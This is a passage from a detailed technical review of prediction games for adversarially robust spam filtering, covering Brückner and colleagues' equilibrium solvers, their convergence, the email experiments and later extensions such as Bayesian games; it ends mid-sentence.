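Both classifiers also work with kernels, which let a learner use a very large set of features without computing them. A kernel function $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two messages as the inner product of their feature vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. An ordinary learner can write its weights as a linear combination of the training messages' feature vectors, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)$. The score of a new message $x$ is then $\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i, x)$, which requires only the kernel.

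In the game, the edited messages must have the same form. Brückner and colleagues therefore restrict the data generator to edits that stay in the span of the training data, which means that every edited message is a combination of the original ones:

$$\phi(\dot{x}_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Xi_{ij}\,\phi(x_i) .$$

The learner now chooses the $n$ numbers $\alpha_i$, and the data generator chooses the $n \times n$ matrix $\Xi$, which is the identity matrix if the generator edits nothing. One can instead give each training message $n$ coordinates that reproduce the kernel values (a kernel PCA map) and play the ordinary linear game, with the same result. Brückner and colleagues did this in their spam experiments, replacing a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words with as many coordinates as there were training messages.

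With squared distance as the penalty, restricting both players to the span of the training data does not change the equilibrium if the full game has only one. The data generator's best response moves each message along $w$, and the learner's best response is a combination of the edited messages, so if one player stays in the span, the other has no reason to leave it. An equilibrium of the restricted game is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game. For a filter based on word counts, a sender gains nothing by adding a word that no training message contains, because the filter gives that word a weight of zero. If the penalty were higher for changing some words than others, the best edit could lie outside the span, and the restriction could then change the equilibrium.

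The edited messages are now points in feature space, so to write one, a sender must find a text with those features, which is known as the pre-image problem. Several texts may fit, and Brückner and colleagues point out that the sender can choose any of them, since all have the same cost for both players. Finding one may require solving a non-convex optimization problem, and for some kernels there may be no exact match. The provider needs only the weights, so it can ignore the problem when it trains its filter. But if no text matches the equilibrium edits, the filter has been trained against messages that nobody could send.

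## Algorithms that compute the equilibrium

An ordinary learner can adjust its weights to lower its cost and stop when the cost no longer falls. A prediction game has two costs, one for each player, and either can rise on the way to the equilibrium. In the earlier example with one spam email, the learner's cost rises from 0.593 with the ordinary filter and no editing to 0.624 at the equilibrium. A solver therefore needs another measure of progress.

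### Why simple methods can cycle

If the players take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move, they can fail to reach the equilibrium. Suppose the sample is one spam message with a single feature, and both players' losses are linear, so only the score $f(w, \dot{x}) = w\dot{x}$ matters. The learner chooses $w$ to raise the score, and the sender chooses $\dot{x}$ to lower it. If $w$ and $\dot{x}$ must lie between −1 and 1, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). But if the learner starts at $w = 1$, the sender answers with $\dot{x} = -1$, the learner switches to $w = -1$, the sender switches to $\dot{x} = 1$, and the learner returns to $w = 1$, so the players repeat this cycle without getting any closer to (0, 0).

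Small steps do not solve the problem. Suppose there are no limits on the two numbers, and both players move at once along their own gradients with step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\dot{x}, \qquad \dot{x} \leftarrow \dot{x} - \eta\, w .$$

With $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the players go from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5), then to (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1.375). Their distance from the equilibrium grows from 1 to 1.12, 1.25 and 1.40. Each step multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so a smaller step size only slows the outward spiral. If the players instead take turns with $\eta = 1$, they return to (1, 0) after six rounds.

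Regularizers can make the equilibrium unique, but these methods may still fail to find it. If we add $\tfrac{\rho}{2}w^2$ to the learner's cost and $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\dot{x}^2$ to the sender's, the game meets Rosen's criterion for any positive $\rho$, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. The best responses become $w = \dot{x}/\rho$ and $\dot{x} = -w/\rho$, cut off at the players' limits. With $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and limits of −1 and 1, players who follow these responses repeat the same cycle as before. Gradient steps converge if they are small enough, but they can be very slow. With $\rho = 0.01$, the step size must be below 0.02, and even the best fixed step size takes about 138,000 steps to cut the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1,000.

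Alternating best responses can work well when regularization is stronger. In the earlier example with one spam email, where both regularization parameters are 1, they take the learner's weight from 0.401 to 0.335 and then 0.348, close to the equilibrium value of 0.346. A provider with thousands of words and messages cannot count on this, so Brückner and Scheffer looked for methods that are guaranteed to converge. They published one solver in 2009 and another in the 2012 paper.

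### Minimizing what the players could save

The solver from 2009 measures progress by how much the players could still save. At any pair of actions, one can ask how far each player could lower its own cost if the others stayed put. As in the uniqueness proof, the data generator counts as $n$ players, one per message. The total possible saving is

$$V(w,\dot{x}) = \Big[\theta_L(w,\dot{x}) - \min_{w'}\theta_L(w',\dot{x})\Big] + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \Big[\theta_G(w,\dot{x}) - \min_{\dot{x}_i'}\theta_G(w,\dot{x}^{(i)})\Big],$$

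where $\dot{x}^{(i)}$ is the transformed sample with only message $i$ changed to $\dot{x}_i'$. The weights $r_i = c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$ are the same as in the proof. Before the minimization, the sum of savings for particular new actions is known as the Nikaido–Isoda function.

$V$ is never negative, because a player can always keep its current choice and save nothing. It is zero exactly when no player can save anything, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In the example with one spam email, the ordinary filter is already the learner's best response to the unedited message, but the sender could lower its cost from 0.914 to 0.886, so $V$ is 0.028. The equilibrium can therefore be found by minimizing $V$, whose lowest value is known in advance to be zero.

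Brückner and colleagues minimize $V$ as follows:

1. Start with any weights $w$ and with the unedited messages, $\dot{x} = x$.
2. Compute the learner's best response $\bar{w}$ to the current $\dot{x}$, and the data generator's best response $\bar{x}$ to the current $w$.
3. Set the direction $d = (\bar{w} - w,\; \bar{x} - \dot{x})$, which points from the current actions to the best responses.
4. Try step sizes $t = 1, \beta, \beta^2, \dots$ until a step of $t\,d$ lowers $V$ by at least $\sigma\, t\,\lVert d\rVert^2$.
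5. Take that step.
6. Stop if the squared length of the step is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, go back to line 2.

In their experiments, $\sigma$ was 0.001, $\beta$ was 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-14}$. If line 4 had to reduce the step size more than 30 times, to below about $10^{-21}$, they stopped the solver and counted the run as a failure.

A full step, $t = 1$, would take both players straight to their best responses, but line 4 prevents this when it would raise $V$. In the two-number game with $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and no limits, $V$ is $1.25\,(w^2 + \dot{x}^2)$. At (1, 0), $V$ is 1.25 and the best responses are $\bar{w} = 0$ and $\bar{x} = -2$. A full step to (0, −2) would raise $V$ to 5, so the solver rejects it. A step size of 0.2 leads to (0.8, −0.4), where $V$ is 1.0, and the next iteration leads to (0.48, −0.64), where $V$ is 0.8. After that, $V$ continues to fall by a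 fifth per iteration.

The search in line 4 is "inexact" because it accepts any step that lowers $V$ enough, not only the best one. Methods that move part of the way towards the best responses are called relaxation methods. They are among the most popular methods for generalized Nash problems, according to *Relaxation Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Inexact Line Search* (von Heusinger and Kanzow, 2008). In those problems, the actions open to one player can depend on what the others choose. The prediction game is simpler because each player's action set is fixed.

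Brückner and colleagues rely on the published version of that work for the convergence of their solver. They cite a result that $d$ is a descent direction for $V$ everywhere except at the equilibrium, provided that the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. The 2012 uniqueness theorem establishes this property, so the conditions that make the equilibrium unique also support the method for finding it.

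Each iteration takes a lot of computation. Finding the learner's best response takes about as much as training an ordinary filter on the edited messages. Finding the data generator's best response takes less when the penalty is squared distance, because every message moves along $w$ and the solver only has to find how far. Line 4 also requires a new pair of best responses for every step size it tries, since $V$ is itself defined by a minimization. The next iteration can reuse the pair from the accepted step.

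### A trial step before each real step

The other solver avoids these nested problems by working directly with the pseudo-gradient $g$. Write $s = (w, \dot{x})$ for a pair of actions. The uniqueness proof used an inequality that every equilibrium satisfies. With convex costs, only equilibria satisfy it, so the solver can look for a pair $s^*$ with

$$g(s^*)^\top (s - s^*) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all allowed } s .$$

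Mathematicians call this condition a variational inequality. If the equilibrium is not on the boundary of the action sets, the condition reduces to $g(s^*) = 0$.

Following $-g$ can lead away from the equilibrium, as the two-number game showed. An extragradient method makes a trial move, looks at the pseudo-gradient there, and uses that information for the real move from the original point. In the version that Brückner and colleagues use, $\Pi$ denotes projection, which replaces a point outside the action sets by the nearest allowed one:

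1. Start with any $w$ and with $\dot{x} = x$.
2. Compute the trial direction $d = \Pi(s - g(s)) - s$.
3. Try $t = 1, \beta, \beta^2, \dots$ until $-g(s + t\,d)^\top d \ge \sigma\,\lVert d\rVert^2$.
4. Set the trial point $\bar{s} = s + t\,d$.
5. Compute the size of the real step, $\gamma = -t\, g(\bar{s})^\top d \,/\, \lVert g(\bar{s})\rVert^2$.
6. Move from $s$ to $\Pi(s - \gamma\, g(\bar{s}))$.
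7. Stop if the squared length of the move is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, go back to line 2.

The formula for $\gamma$ makes the real step end exactly on the flat surface through $\bar{s}$ at right angles to $g(\bar{s})$. Because $g$ is monotone, the equilibrium lies on this surface or on the side that $-g(\bar{s})$ points to. The test in line 3 ensures that the current point $s$ lies strictly on the other side. The step therefore brings the players closer to every point on the surface or beyond it, including the equilibrium. The final projection cannot undo this gain, since the equilibrium is an allowed point.

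This argument also works for the game without regularizers, where plain gradient steps spiral outwards. From the same starting point, and with action sets wide enough not to matter, the two methods give:

| Iteration | Plain gradient, $\eta = \tfrac12$ | Distance | Extragradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.75, −1) | 1.25 | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 |
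| 3 | (0.25, −1.375) | 1.40 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.35 |

In the first iteration, a pseudo-gradient step from (1, 0) changes only the sender's number and gives the trial point (1, −1). A pseudo-gradient step from the trial point would lower the learner's weight as well. The actual step has $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and lowers both numbers by one half.

When $\rho = 0.01$, the solver cuts the distance by a factor of 1,000 in 20 iterations, compared with about 138,000 plain gradient steps.

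Each iteration evaluates the pseudo-gradient at least twice, once at the current point and once at the trial point, plus once more for each step size that line 3 rejects. It also computes two projections. Brückner and colleagues use balls as action sets, so a projection only shortens a vector that is too long. For convergence, they cite a textbook theorem by Geiger and Kanzow, which applies whenever the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold.

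### Testing whether the solvers agree

Both guarantees depend on the bound from the uniqueness theorem, which is $\rho_L\rho_G \ge 1$ for Nash logistic regression with equal cost factors. Brückner and colleagues tested what happens when a provider violates it. They set $\rho_G$ to 1, 4, 16 or 64 and varied $\rho_L$ so that the product ranged from 2 down to a small fraction of 1. They repeated each setting ten times, each time with 400 emails drawn at random from a commercial provider's mail. In each repetition, they ran the extragradient solver from a random starting point until it converged, then ran the line search solver on the same emails from a different random point. After each iteration of the line search, they measured the distance from its weights to the extragradient solution.

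When the product was 2 or 1, the solvers always reached the same equilibrium, up to numerical accuracy. They also agreed in every repetition when the product was ½ or ¼, which violate the bound by factors of 2 and 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

The size of these violations is unclear. The text of the 2012 paper gives factors of 8 and 16, but the figure legend lists products of $2^{-4}$ and $2^{-6}$, which are violations by factors of 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint and Brückner's thesis contain the same mismatch. Both the text and the legend include a factor of 16, so a cautious reading is that the solvers were reliable up to a factor of 4 but not at 16.

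Theory can explain some of the agreement below the bound. The eigenvalue condition behind the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium at a product of ½ if at least two-thirds of the sample is spam. Brückner reports that spam made up between 65 and 77 percent of the email collections in his experiments, so many of the samples probably met this condition. At a product of ¼, the condition would require the whole sample to be spam, so the agreement there is purely empirical. Brückner and colleagues conclude only that either the equilibrium is still unique or a second one is unlikely to be found.

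The test could also easily miss a second equilibrium that attracts few starting points, because each repetition used a new sample and so each game had only two runs, one per solver. A failed run doesn't prove that there are several equilibria either. Below the bound, $g$ may no longer be monotone, and then the guarantees for both solvers no longer hold, even if the equilibrium is unique.

A provider in this situation can at least check the result by computing $V$. If $V$ is zero, up to rounding error, the solver has found an equilibrium. A short final step is weaker evidence, because a solver can also take short steps when it is far from an equilibrium. Neither check shows that the equilibrium is the only one.

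### Running time

Brückner and colleagues timed both solvers on samples of 50 to 3,200 emails. The line search usually needed only a few iterations, but each one requires solving several optimization problems, so the full search took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier. Each iteration of the extragradient solver takes much less computation, but the solver often needed several thousand of them. The results did not show which solver was faster.

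The computation is demanding partly because the problem is large. In these experiments, each of the $n$ training emails had $n$ coordinates, so the players together chose $n^2 + n$ numbers, or 160,400 for 400 emails and more than ten million for 3,200.

The scale of the gradients may explain why the extragradient solver took so many iterations. With equal cost factors, the part of the pseudo-gradient that belongs to message $i$ is

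$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell_G'(w^\top\dot{x}_i, y_i)\,w + \rho_G(\dot{x}_i - x_i)\Big].$$

Because of the factor $1/n$, a step of size 1 closes about $\rho_G/n$ of the gap between a message and its best edit. With 3,200 emails and $\rho_G = 8$, the value that Brückner and colleagues chose for Nash logistic regression, each step closes about 0.25 percent of the gap. Cutting the gap by a factor of 1,000 would take about 2,800 steps, which fits the iteration counts they report.

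If this is the cause, measuring the edits in units $\sqrt{n}$ times larger would fix it by cancelling the factor $1/n$ in each step. This changes neither the equilibrium nor the monotonicity of the game, because it only rescales the directions in which the pseudo-Jacobian has to be positive definite.

### Methods for larger samples

Korpelevich introduced extragradient methods in 1976. Later results, published after Brückner and colleagues' solvers, show how fast these methods converge in games that are monotone but meet no stronger condition, such as the two-number game without regularizers. Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for smooth zero-sum games of this kind, the error of an extragradient method's last point shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations. The error of the average of all the points shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/T$. In 2022, Cai, Oikonomou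 and Zheng proved the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for the last point in monotone games with restricted action sets, whether or not the games are zero-sum.

A prediction game that meets the 2012 bound has a stronger property, so these rates are too pessimistic for it. Its pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone, which means that for some $\mu > 0$ and any two pairs of actions,

$$\big(g(s) - g(s')\big)^\top(s - s') \ge \mu\,\lVert s - s'\rVert^2 .$$

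For such games, an extragradient method with a suitable step size cuts the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed percentage in every iteration. If $K$ is the largest rate at which $g$ can change, the number of iterations this method needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $K/\mu$. For plain gradient steps, the standard bound on the number of iterations grows with $(K/\mu)^2$. In the two-number game with $\rho = 0.01$, $K/\mu$ is about 100, which is why the gap between the two methods was so large.

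For equal cost factors and squared-length regularizers, the eigenvalue formula from the uniqueness proof gives a value for $\mu$. In the rescaled units, it is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\rho_L + \rho_G - \sqrt{(\rho_L - \rho_G)^2 + 4\tau^2}\Big),$$

which does not depend on the number of messages. With $\rho_L = \rho_G = 2$ and logistic losses, it is above 1. With $\rho_G = 8$ and $\rho_L = 0.25$, the product is still 2, well within the bound, but the guaranteed value is only about 0.12. A lightly regularized learner can therefore have a unique equilibrium that takes a long time to compute. If the product falls below the bound, $g$ may not be monotone at all, and then none of these rates applies.

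With millions of messages, even one full evaluation of the pseudo-gradient is slow. Ordinary learners therefore estimate the gradient from a small random batch of messages at each step, which adds noise. Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2020 that this noise can stop an extragradient method from converging even in simple bilinear games, and that making the trial steps larger than the real ones can restore convergence. The noise matters less in a strongly monotone game, where steps that shrink at a suitable rate are enough to average it out.

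Batches are also easy to use in the prediction game because, with squared distance as the penalty, the best edit to a message depends on the weights but not on any other message. Let $h(w)$ be the learner's gradient $\nabla_w\theta_L$ with the best edits substituted for $\dot{x}$. The equilibrium weights solve $h(w) = 0$, as long as the equilibrium is not on the edge of the action sets. If the pseudo-Jacobian of the game is positive definite, so is the matrix of derivatives of $h$, because eliminating the edits preserves positive definiteness. The solver can then work with the weights alone, which reduces the number of unknowns from 160,400 to 400 for a sample of 400 emails.

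A batch of randomly chosen messages gives an unbiased estimate of $h(w)$, so the learner can train almost as usual. It draws a batch, computes the best edit to each message, takes a small gradient step on the edited messages, and repeats. In the example with one spam email, steps of size ½ take the weight from 0.401 to 0.363, then 0.351, then 0.348. The steps must stay small because retraining fully on the edited messages each time would alternate best responses, which can cycle. The learner must also treat the edits as fixed when it computes its gradient. If it accounted for how its weights affect the edits, it would be solving the Stackelberg game instead.

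## What the spam-filtering experiments showed

An equilibrium filter minimizes regularized loss on the edited training sample, but a mail provider cares about mistakes on messages that arrive later. Brückner and colleagues therefore tested Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine (Nash SVM) on stored email, first against a simulated sender and then on real mail from later months and years.

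### Four collections of email

| Corpus | Emails | Distinct terms | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 – April 2010 | Mail from a commercial email provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 – May 2006 | Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 – March 2010 | The researchers' own mail, including newsletters |
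| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April – July 2007 | A benchmark from NIST, the US standards institute |

The mailing-list corpus combines legitimate mail from mailing lists with spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. According to Brückner, the lists were about information technology, so technical vocabulary alone may separate many of the legitimate messages from the spam.

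In the main experiments, Brückner and colleagues trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, drawn at random from the oldest mail in a corpus. They compared the Nash filters with four others. Two were ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary SVM. The third was an SVM with the trigonometric loss but no opponent, which shows how much of the Nash SVM's performance comes from that loss. The fourth was the Invar-SVM, a worst-case filter trained on the assumption that an opponent will delete the most informative words from each spam message.

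They scored every filter by its F-measure, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure is their harmonic mean,

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of spam messages blocked, $FP$ the number of legitimate messages blocked and $FN$ the number of spam messages delivered. A perfect filter scores 1.

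This is an odd measure for a provider because it counts a lost legitimate message and a delivered spam message as equally bad, although losing a legitimate message is usually far worse. It also gives high scores to crude filters when most mail is spam. In these corpora, where 65 to 77 percent of the mail is spam, a filter that blocked everything would score between 0.79 and 0.87.

### A penalty that old mail does not reveal

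Before the main tests, Brückner and colleagues had to choose the two regularization parameters. An ordinary learner can try several values of $\rho_L$ and keep the one that works best on held-out labelled messages. This method doesn't work for $\rho_G$, which sets how heavily the sender is penalized for edits, because it would require labelled mail that senders have already changed in response to the filter. No such mail exists when the provider trains the filter.

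The researchers split each corpus by date. They trained on the 2,000 oldest emails, chose the parameters on the next 2,000 and tested on all later ones. They reasoned that senders would already have changed their messages somewhat between the first group and the second, so the second group might indicate how hard such changes were to make.

Tuning on the second group worked for $\rho_L$, since for any fixed $\rho_G$ the value that did best there was close to the best value for the later mail. But changing $\rho_G$ hardly affected the F-measure on the second group, although both parameters affected it much more on the later mail. Brückner and colleagues concluded that $\rho_G$ is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the senders. They fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM in all four corpora, because these values had generally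 done best on the second group across many values of $\rho_L$. They used the same procedure to choose how many words the Invar-SVM's opponent could delete from each spam message, and set the limit at 25.

In these experiments, the learner had to guess a central part of the sender's cost function, although the theory assumes the learner knows it. The same guess was used for a provider's customers in 2010 and for mailing lists in 1999. The filters' later success suggests that a rough guess can be good enough, but a provider still has no reliable way to tell in advance if its guess is bad.

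### Against a simulated sender

Nobody knows whether real spammers play an equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues first simulated a sender who does. The learner computed its filter from one sample of 400 emails. The sender took a different sample of 400, solved the game for that sample and edited the messages accordingly. The researchers then measured how well ordinary and Nash filters classified the sender's messages before and after the edits. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each corpus.

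| Corpus | Type of filter | Ordinary, unedited mail | Ordinary, edited mail | Nash, unedited mail | Nash, edited mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Logistic | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | Logistic | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | Logistic | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| Provider | SVM | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
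| Mailing lists | SVM | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Private | SVM | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | SVM | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the edits raised the number of mistakes ordinary logistic regression made from about 17 to about 35 per 400 messages. Nash logistic regression made about 30 with or without the edits. In all four corpora, the Nash filters did significantly better than the ordinary ones on edited mail.

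On unedited mail, the ordinary filters were usually better, so whether a Nash filter is worth using depends on how often senders edit. If senders either edit as the model predicts or not at all, Nash logistic regression has the higher average score only when they edit more than about 72 percent of the time for the provider's mail, about 65 percent for the private mail, and about 14 percent for the mailing lists and TREC 2007. On unedited mail, the Nash SVM trailed its ordinary version by less than Nash logistic regression did, and on TREC 2007 it did slightly better than the ordinary SVM.

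These results were not guaranteed, because the filter minimizes a smooth loss on its own sample, while the test counts mistakes on a different one. But the simulated sender has the cost function that the learner assumed, with the same $\rho_G$, and plays the strategy that the learner expected. The test therefore shows that the method works as intended when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in practice.

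The simulation also leaves out a sender who knows which filter it faces. Even when the learner used an ordinary filter, the sender made the edits that would be best against a Nash filter. Edits tailored to the ordinary filter might have done more damage.

### How the simulated sender edits

For each corpus, Brückner and colleagues counted the words that the adversary adds to and deletes from the training messages at equilibrium. The table gives the averages per message.

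| Corpus | Filter | Added to spam | Deleted from spam | Added to legitimate mail | Deleted from legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Nash logistic regression | 22.5 | 31.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Provider | Nash SVM | 17.9 | 23.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mailing lists | Nash logistic regression | 8.6 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mailing lists | Nash SVM | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Private | Nash logistic regression | 24.3 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
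| Private | Nash SVM | 15.6 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TREC 2007 | Nash logistic regression | 15.0 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TREC 2007 | Nash SVM | 11.1 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In all four corpora, the data generator barely edits legitimate mail. How much it edits spam differs between corpora, even though $\rho_G$ is the same. Brückner attributes the difference to $\rho_L$, which he tuned separately for each corpus.

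These numbers are sums of fractions, so a change of 0.01 in each of a hundred words counts as one word.

The word counts also suggest that the tuned filters did not meet the condition for a unique equilibrium. For Nash logistic regression with $\rho_G = 8$, the theorem requires $\rho_L$ to be at least 1/8. If $\rho_L = 1/8$, the length of $w$ is at most 3.33, by the earlier argument about the size of the weights, and no edit can be longer than an eighth of that, or 0.42. But the edits to the provider's spam add up to about 54 words per message, and an edit that short could reach this total only by changing more than 16,000 different words, each by about 0.003 on average. It is more plausible that $\rho_L$ was much smaller, which would allow longer edits to fewer words.

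Brückner and colleagues also measured how the amount of editing depends on $\rho_G$, with $\rho_L$ fixed at $1/n$, which is 0.0025 for 400 emails. At $\rho_G = 8$, the product $\rho_L \rho_G$ is 0.02, which is one fiftieth of the bound and well outside the range in which the two solvers reliably agreed. The accuracy results therefore probably come from games in which nobody knows whether the equilibrium is unique, and they are weak evidence that uniqueness matters in practice.

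### On later mail

The more realistic test used no simulated sender. Brückner and colleagues trained each filter 20 times on different samples of old mail and applied it to the later mail without retraining. They divided the later mail in each corpus into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons for every pair of filters. A filter won a comparison if its average F-measure was significantly higher at the 5 percent level. The table lists the Nash filters' wins and losses, and comparisons without a significant difference count as neither.

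| Filter | SVM | Logistic regression | SVM with trigonometric loss | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57:8 | 59:5 | 70:2 | 57:5 |
| Nash SVM | 65:2 | 71:2 | 74:2 | 57:3 |

The Nash SVM beat Nash logistic regression 30 to 22. Something about training on edited messages must have helped it outperform the ordinary SVM. The trigonometric loss does not explain that advantage, because a model using this loss without an adversary lost to the ordinary SVM 53 to 0.

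The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. The significance test compares filters trained on different samples of the same old mail, so it shows that the difference isn't due to which 400 emails the learner drew, but not that the result would hold for another provider's mail. The same 20 filters are also used in all 20 periods of a corpus, so the evidence is closer to four experiments than to 80. A win can also be small, since the ratios don't include the size of the difference.

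The Nash filters did particularly well on the provider's mail, but on TREC 2007 all methods scored similarly, with the Nash SVM slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues believe that TREC covers too short a period for the mail to have changed much. If they are right, a provider that retrains its filter every few weeks might also see little benefit, because its mail would have just as little time to change. The largest gains came on mail up to several years newer than the filters' training data.

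### The comparison with worst-case filters

The Nash filters beat the Invar-SVM, which assumes a worst-case opponent, but the two approaches differ both in the opponent's aims and in the edits it can make. The Invar-SVM's opponent can only delete words from spam, while the data generator in a Nash game can also add them. Adding innocent words is a common trick, so the Nash filters may have won because they were trained against it, rather than because they avoided worst-case modelling. A fair test would allow both opponents the same edits.

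The margin also depends on which worst-case filter serves as the baseline. A 2011 preprint by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer used a different one, based on a method by Globerson and Roweis, which guards against the deletion of up to 25 words. Against it, Nash logistic regression had only 22 significant wins and 4 losses, and the Nash SVM had 24 wins and 3 losses, so in each case more than 50 of the 80 comparisons showed no significant difference. The published paper replaces this baseline with the Invar-SVM and reports identical results for all other pairs of filters. The older baseline also beat the ordinary SVM 16:13, whereas the Invar-SVM lost to it 20:30. The Nash filters still beat the stronger baseline, but by much less than they beat the Invar-SVM in the published table.

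### Why the Nash filters might have won

Brückner and colleagues attribute the results to the sender's reaction, which is built into the training of the Nash filters but not of the ordinary ones. But the senders in these corpora could not have reacted to the Nash filters, because the mail was collected before the researchers trained them. Spammers may have reacted to other filters in use at the time, and their edits may have resembled those in the model. The experiment does not separate such edits from other changes in the mail.

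In his thesis, Brückner tried to adapt logistic regression to later mail by giving more weight to the old messages that most resembled it. None of the four methods he tested significantly improved the filter, except on the mailing lists. He suspects that the later spam came from campaigns on new topics that had no close equivalents in the old mail. A change of topic alters the words in spam whatever the filter does.

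A simpler explanation is that the Nash filters block more mail. They learn from spam whose scores the data generator has lowered, so they give unedited spam higher scores than they otherwise would, and they may also block some legitimate messages. Blocking more mail can raise the F-measure here because each filter learned from samples that were half spam, while about two-thirds to three-quarters of the mail in the corpora was spam.

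One of Brückner's sequential games supports the same conclusion. In that game, the sender's edits lower every message's score by the same amount. Training against this sender mostly makes the filter leave a wider safety margin for spam, and provides very little information about which words spammers will change. The resulting filter still beat the ordinary SVM 51:9 on the same corpora.

An ordinary filter with a lower threshold for blocking might do just as well, and a provider could then get the benefit without computing an equilibrium. The F-measure alone is not enough to rule this out. Testing such filters, and reporting lost legitimate mail and delivered spam separately, would help to settle the question.

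### More training data, smaller advantage

Brückner and colleagues also varied the size of the training sample from the provider's corpus, from 50 to 3,200 emails. The Nash filters outperformed the ordinary ones most with small and medium samples, and the gap narrowed as the samples grew.

The Nash filters may partly have been making up for a shortage of data, as a stronger regularizer can, because more examples of old spam would not obviously remove an advantage that came only from anticipating new tricks. Or an ordinary filter with more data may spread its weight over more words, so that a sender gains less from changing a few of them. The experiment is compatible with both explanations.

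The result limits the method's practical value. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails and that not all of his methods can be applied directly at that scale. The Nash filters also take much longer to train. They seem most useful where labelled data are scarce, as with a new service or a new kind of abuse.

### Follow-up work

It is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has repeated the 2012 experiments. An outsider would find it hard to obtain a provider's mail or the researchers' private mail. TREC 2007 is a standard benchmark, but the Nash filters gained least on it.

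Later papers built on the method but did not settle how well the original filters work. Großhans and Scheffer looked for a way to compute equilibria in parallel in *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent* (2015). Scheffer co-wrote the earlier papers, so this is not independent work.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the game to players who randomize their moves. The uniqueness proof no longer applies, because the SVM learner has an adjustable threshold that the regularizer does not penalize. The paper keeps this threshold on the grounds that changing the SVM to force a unique equilibrium might make the filter worse, and it reports that the resulting classifiers are competitive with other leading methods. This is some evidence that prediction games can be useful without a guarantee of uniqueness, but the 2012 experiments used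 a different game.

All the accuracy results described here for Nash logistic regression and the Nash SVM come from tests on emails, the newest of which date from April 2010. Brückner left tests in other fields, such as network intrusion and card fraud, to future work.

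## Unknown costs, randomized play and several learners

Brückner and colleagues assumed that the learner knows the senders' costs, that each player chooses one action without randomizing, and that all mail providers act as a single learner. Other researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time and asked whether the equilibrium is still unique.

### A learner that is unsure of the data generator's costs

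Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, replaced the learner's exact knowledge with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the data generator's possible costs. Their learner performs regression, so it predicts a number instead of a class. The correct value for instance $i$ is $y_i$, but the data generator wants the prediction to be close to a target $z_i$. With squared losses, typical costs are

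$$\theta_L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,(w^\top\dot{x}_i - y_i)^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \theta_G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,(w^\top\dot{x}_i - z_i)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

The data generator knows its own cost factors $c_G$, but the learner knows only their prior distribution. The factors need not sum to one here, and doubling all of them has the same effect on the edits as halving the penalty for editing. A prior over the factors can therefore also represent uncertainty about $\rho_G$, the parameter that old mail did not reveal in the spam experiments.

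The data generator's strategy is now a rule $\sigma$ that gives a transformed sample for every possible list $c_G$ of cost factors. In a Bayesian equilibrium $(w^*, \sigma^*)$, the weights $w^*$ minimize the learner's average cost over the prior given $\sigma^*$, and $\sigma^*(c_G)$ is the data generator's best response to $w^*$ for each $c_G$. If the prior puts all its probability on one list, the Bayesian equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

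For squared losses, the best response has an explicit formula, which Guo and colleagues take from the 2013 paper:

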